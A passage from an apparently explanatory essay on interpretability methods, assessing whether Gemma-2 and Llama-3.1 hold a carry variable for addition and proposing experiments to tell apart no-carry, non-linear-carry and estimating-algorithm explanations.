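Their experiment on controlling the answer is more informative because it doesn't depend on the constructed pairs. They requested the sum either with or without a carry, and copied the subspace at layer 21 from the training prompt that best matched the request. Gemma-2 gave the requested sum 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the subspace held a carry that could be moved from one sum to another, the success rate should have been much higher.

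A learned edit did better, producing the requested sum 64% or 75% of the time, depending on the training objective. But the subspace and the edit were trained together for this experiment to control the answer, so its success doesn't show that Gemma-2 normally keeps a carry in that subspace.

| Requirement (carry) | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result beats a random subspace | Passed | Passed | Best scores of 46% and 66%, against 26% |
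| The result beats copying the finished answer | Failed | Passed | The same scores, against 50% |
| Swaps from ordinary sums transfer the carry | Failed | Not tested | 50.8% in Gemma-2, with chance at 50% |
| Other variables stay the same | Not tested | Not tested | No scores by kind of pair |
| The network needs the site | Not tested | Not tested | No ablation |
| The result beats a geometry-matched or shuffled-label null | Not tested | Not tested | |
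| The result beats an untrained network | Not tested | Not tested | |
| The result holds for unfamiliar wording | Not tested | Not tested | Six templates, with no separate score for a new one |

For Gemma-2, the strongest supportable sentence is: *Linear searches at two token positions did not find a subspace that transfers the carry between sums.* For Llama-3.1, it is: *On sums that the model answers correctly, swapping a trained subspace gives the answer predicted by the carry on about two-thirds of the benchmark's pairs, but it is unclear whether the subspace holds the carry.*

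### Reading a failed search

A failed search is evidence about the places and forms it covered. The benchmark's search covered the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. All its trained methods swap directions, neurons or learned features, and their settings weren't tuned exhaustively. Gemma-2 gets only 74% of additions right, compared with 95% for Llama-3.1, so it may be a poor place to look for a clean addition algorithm. *MIB* says that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly.

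The network might have no variable for the carry. It might instead connect many combinations of digits directly to their answers, so that nothing inside it takes one value for sums with a carry and another for sums without.

Another is that **the variable is in a form the method can't find**. The carry might share its directions with another variable, so no rotation separates them, or the network might spread it over several tokens, so swapping one has little effect.

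The network might also use a different addition algorithm. For example, it could estimate that 17+25 is about 41, work out separately that the answer ends in 2, and choose the number nearest 41 with that last digit. Such a network has no carry either, but it has other variables to find.

Existing work makes each of these plausible. Muratore and Mathis cite research by Quirke and Barez in which transformers trained on addition compute a carry. Arad and colleagues cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin and colleagues (2025), whose subtitle describes language models as solving math "with a bag of heuristics".

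Before interpreting the failure, a researcher should check that the search can find a carry where one exists. *PLOT* comes close to such a check. DAS reached 99.1% for the internal carries of a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers. But that network reads the digits from right to left and has only 16 numbers in its state, so the carry, or the digits that determine it, must pass through those 16 numbers. For its circuit tests, *MIB* trained a small transformer to use a known circuit for the Mary and John task. A researcher could do better by similarly training a copy of Llama to hold the carry at a known site and then running the benchmark's search on it. If the search misses the planted carry, its failure in the original Llama is only weak evidence that the carry is absent there.

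The easiest next step is to score Llama-3.1's existing subspace separately on random pairs with different carries. If it succeeds on most of them, the search has found more than the total score reflects. If it fails, two further experiments would help distinguish the three explanations.

To test for a carry that the linear search missed, the researcher would repeat the search with a slightly more flexible alignment map and with swaps at several tokens at once. Flexible maps can succeed for the wrong reasons, so she would hold out some combinations of ones digits for testing. She would also run the same search on an early checkpoint that can't yet add. A high score in the finished model but not in the checkpoint would suggest that the model does represent the carry.

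To test for the estimating algorithm, she would look for a site that holds the last digit of the answer and copy its activation from 59+19 into 17+25. The copied digit is 8, so an estimating network should output 38, the number ending in 8 closest to its estimate of 41. A network using the schoolbook algorithm would keep the leading 4 and output 48. Transferring both ones digits would also give 48, since 19+29 = 48, and transferring the finished answer would give 78. None of these alternatives easily explains an output of 38, so getting it consistently on many such pairs would be good evidence for the estimating algorithm.

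If both experiments fail but the search finds the planted carry, the most likely explanation is that the network has no carry variable. That conclusion still covers only the sites and forms the researcher searched, and the estimating algorithm is only one of many ways to add without a carry.
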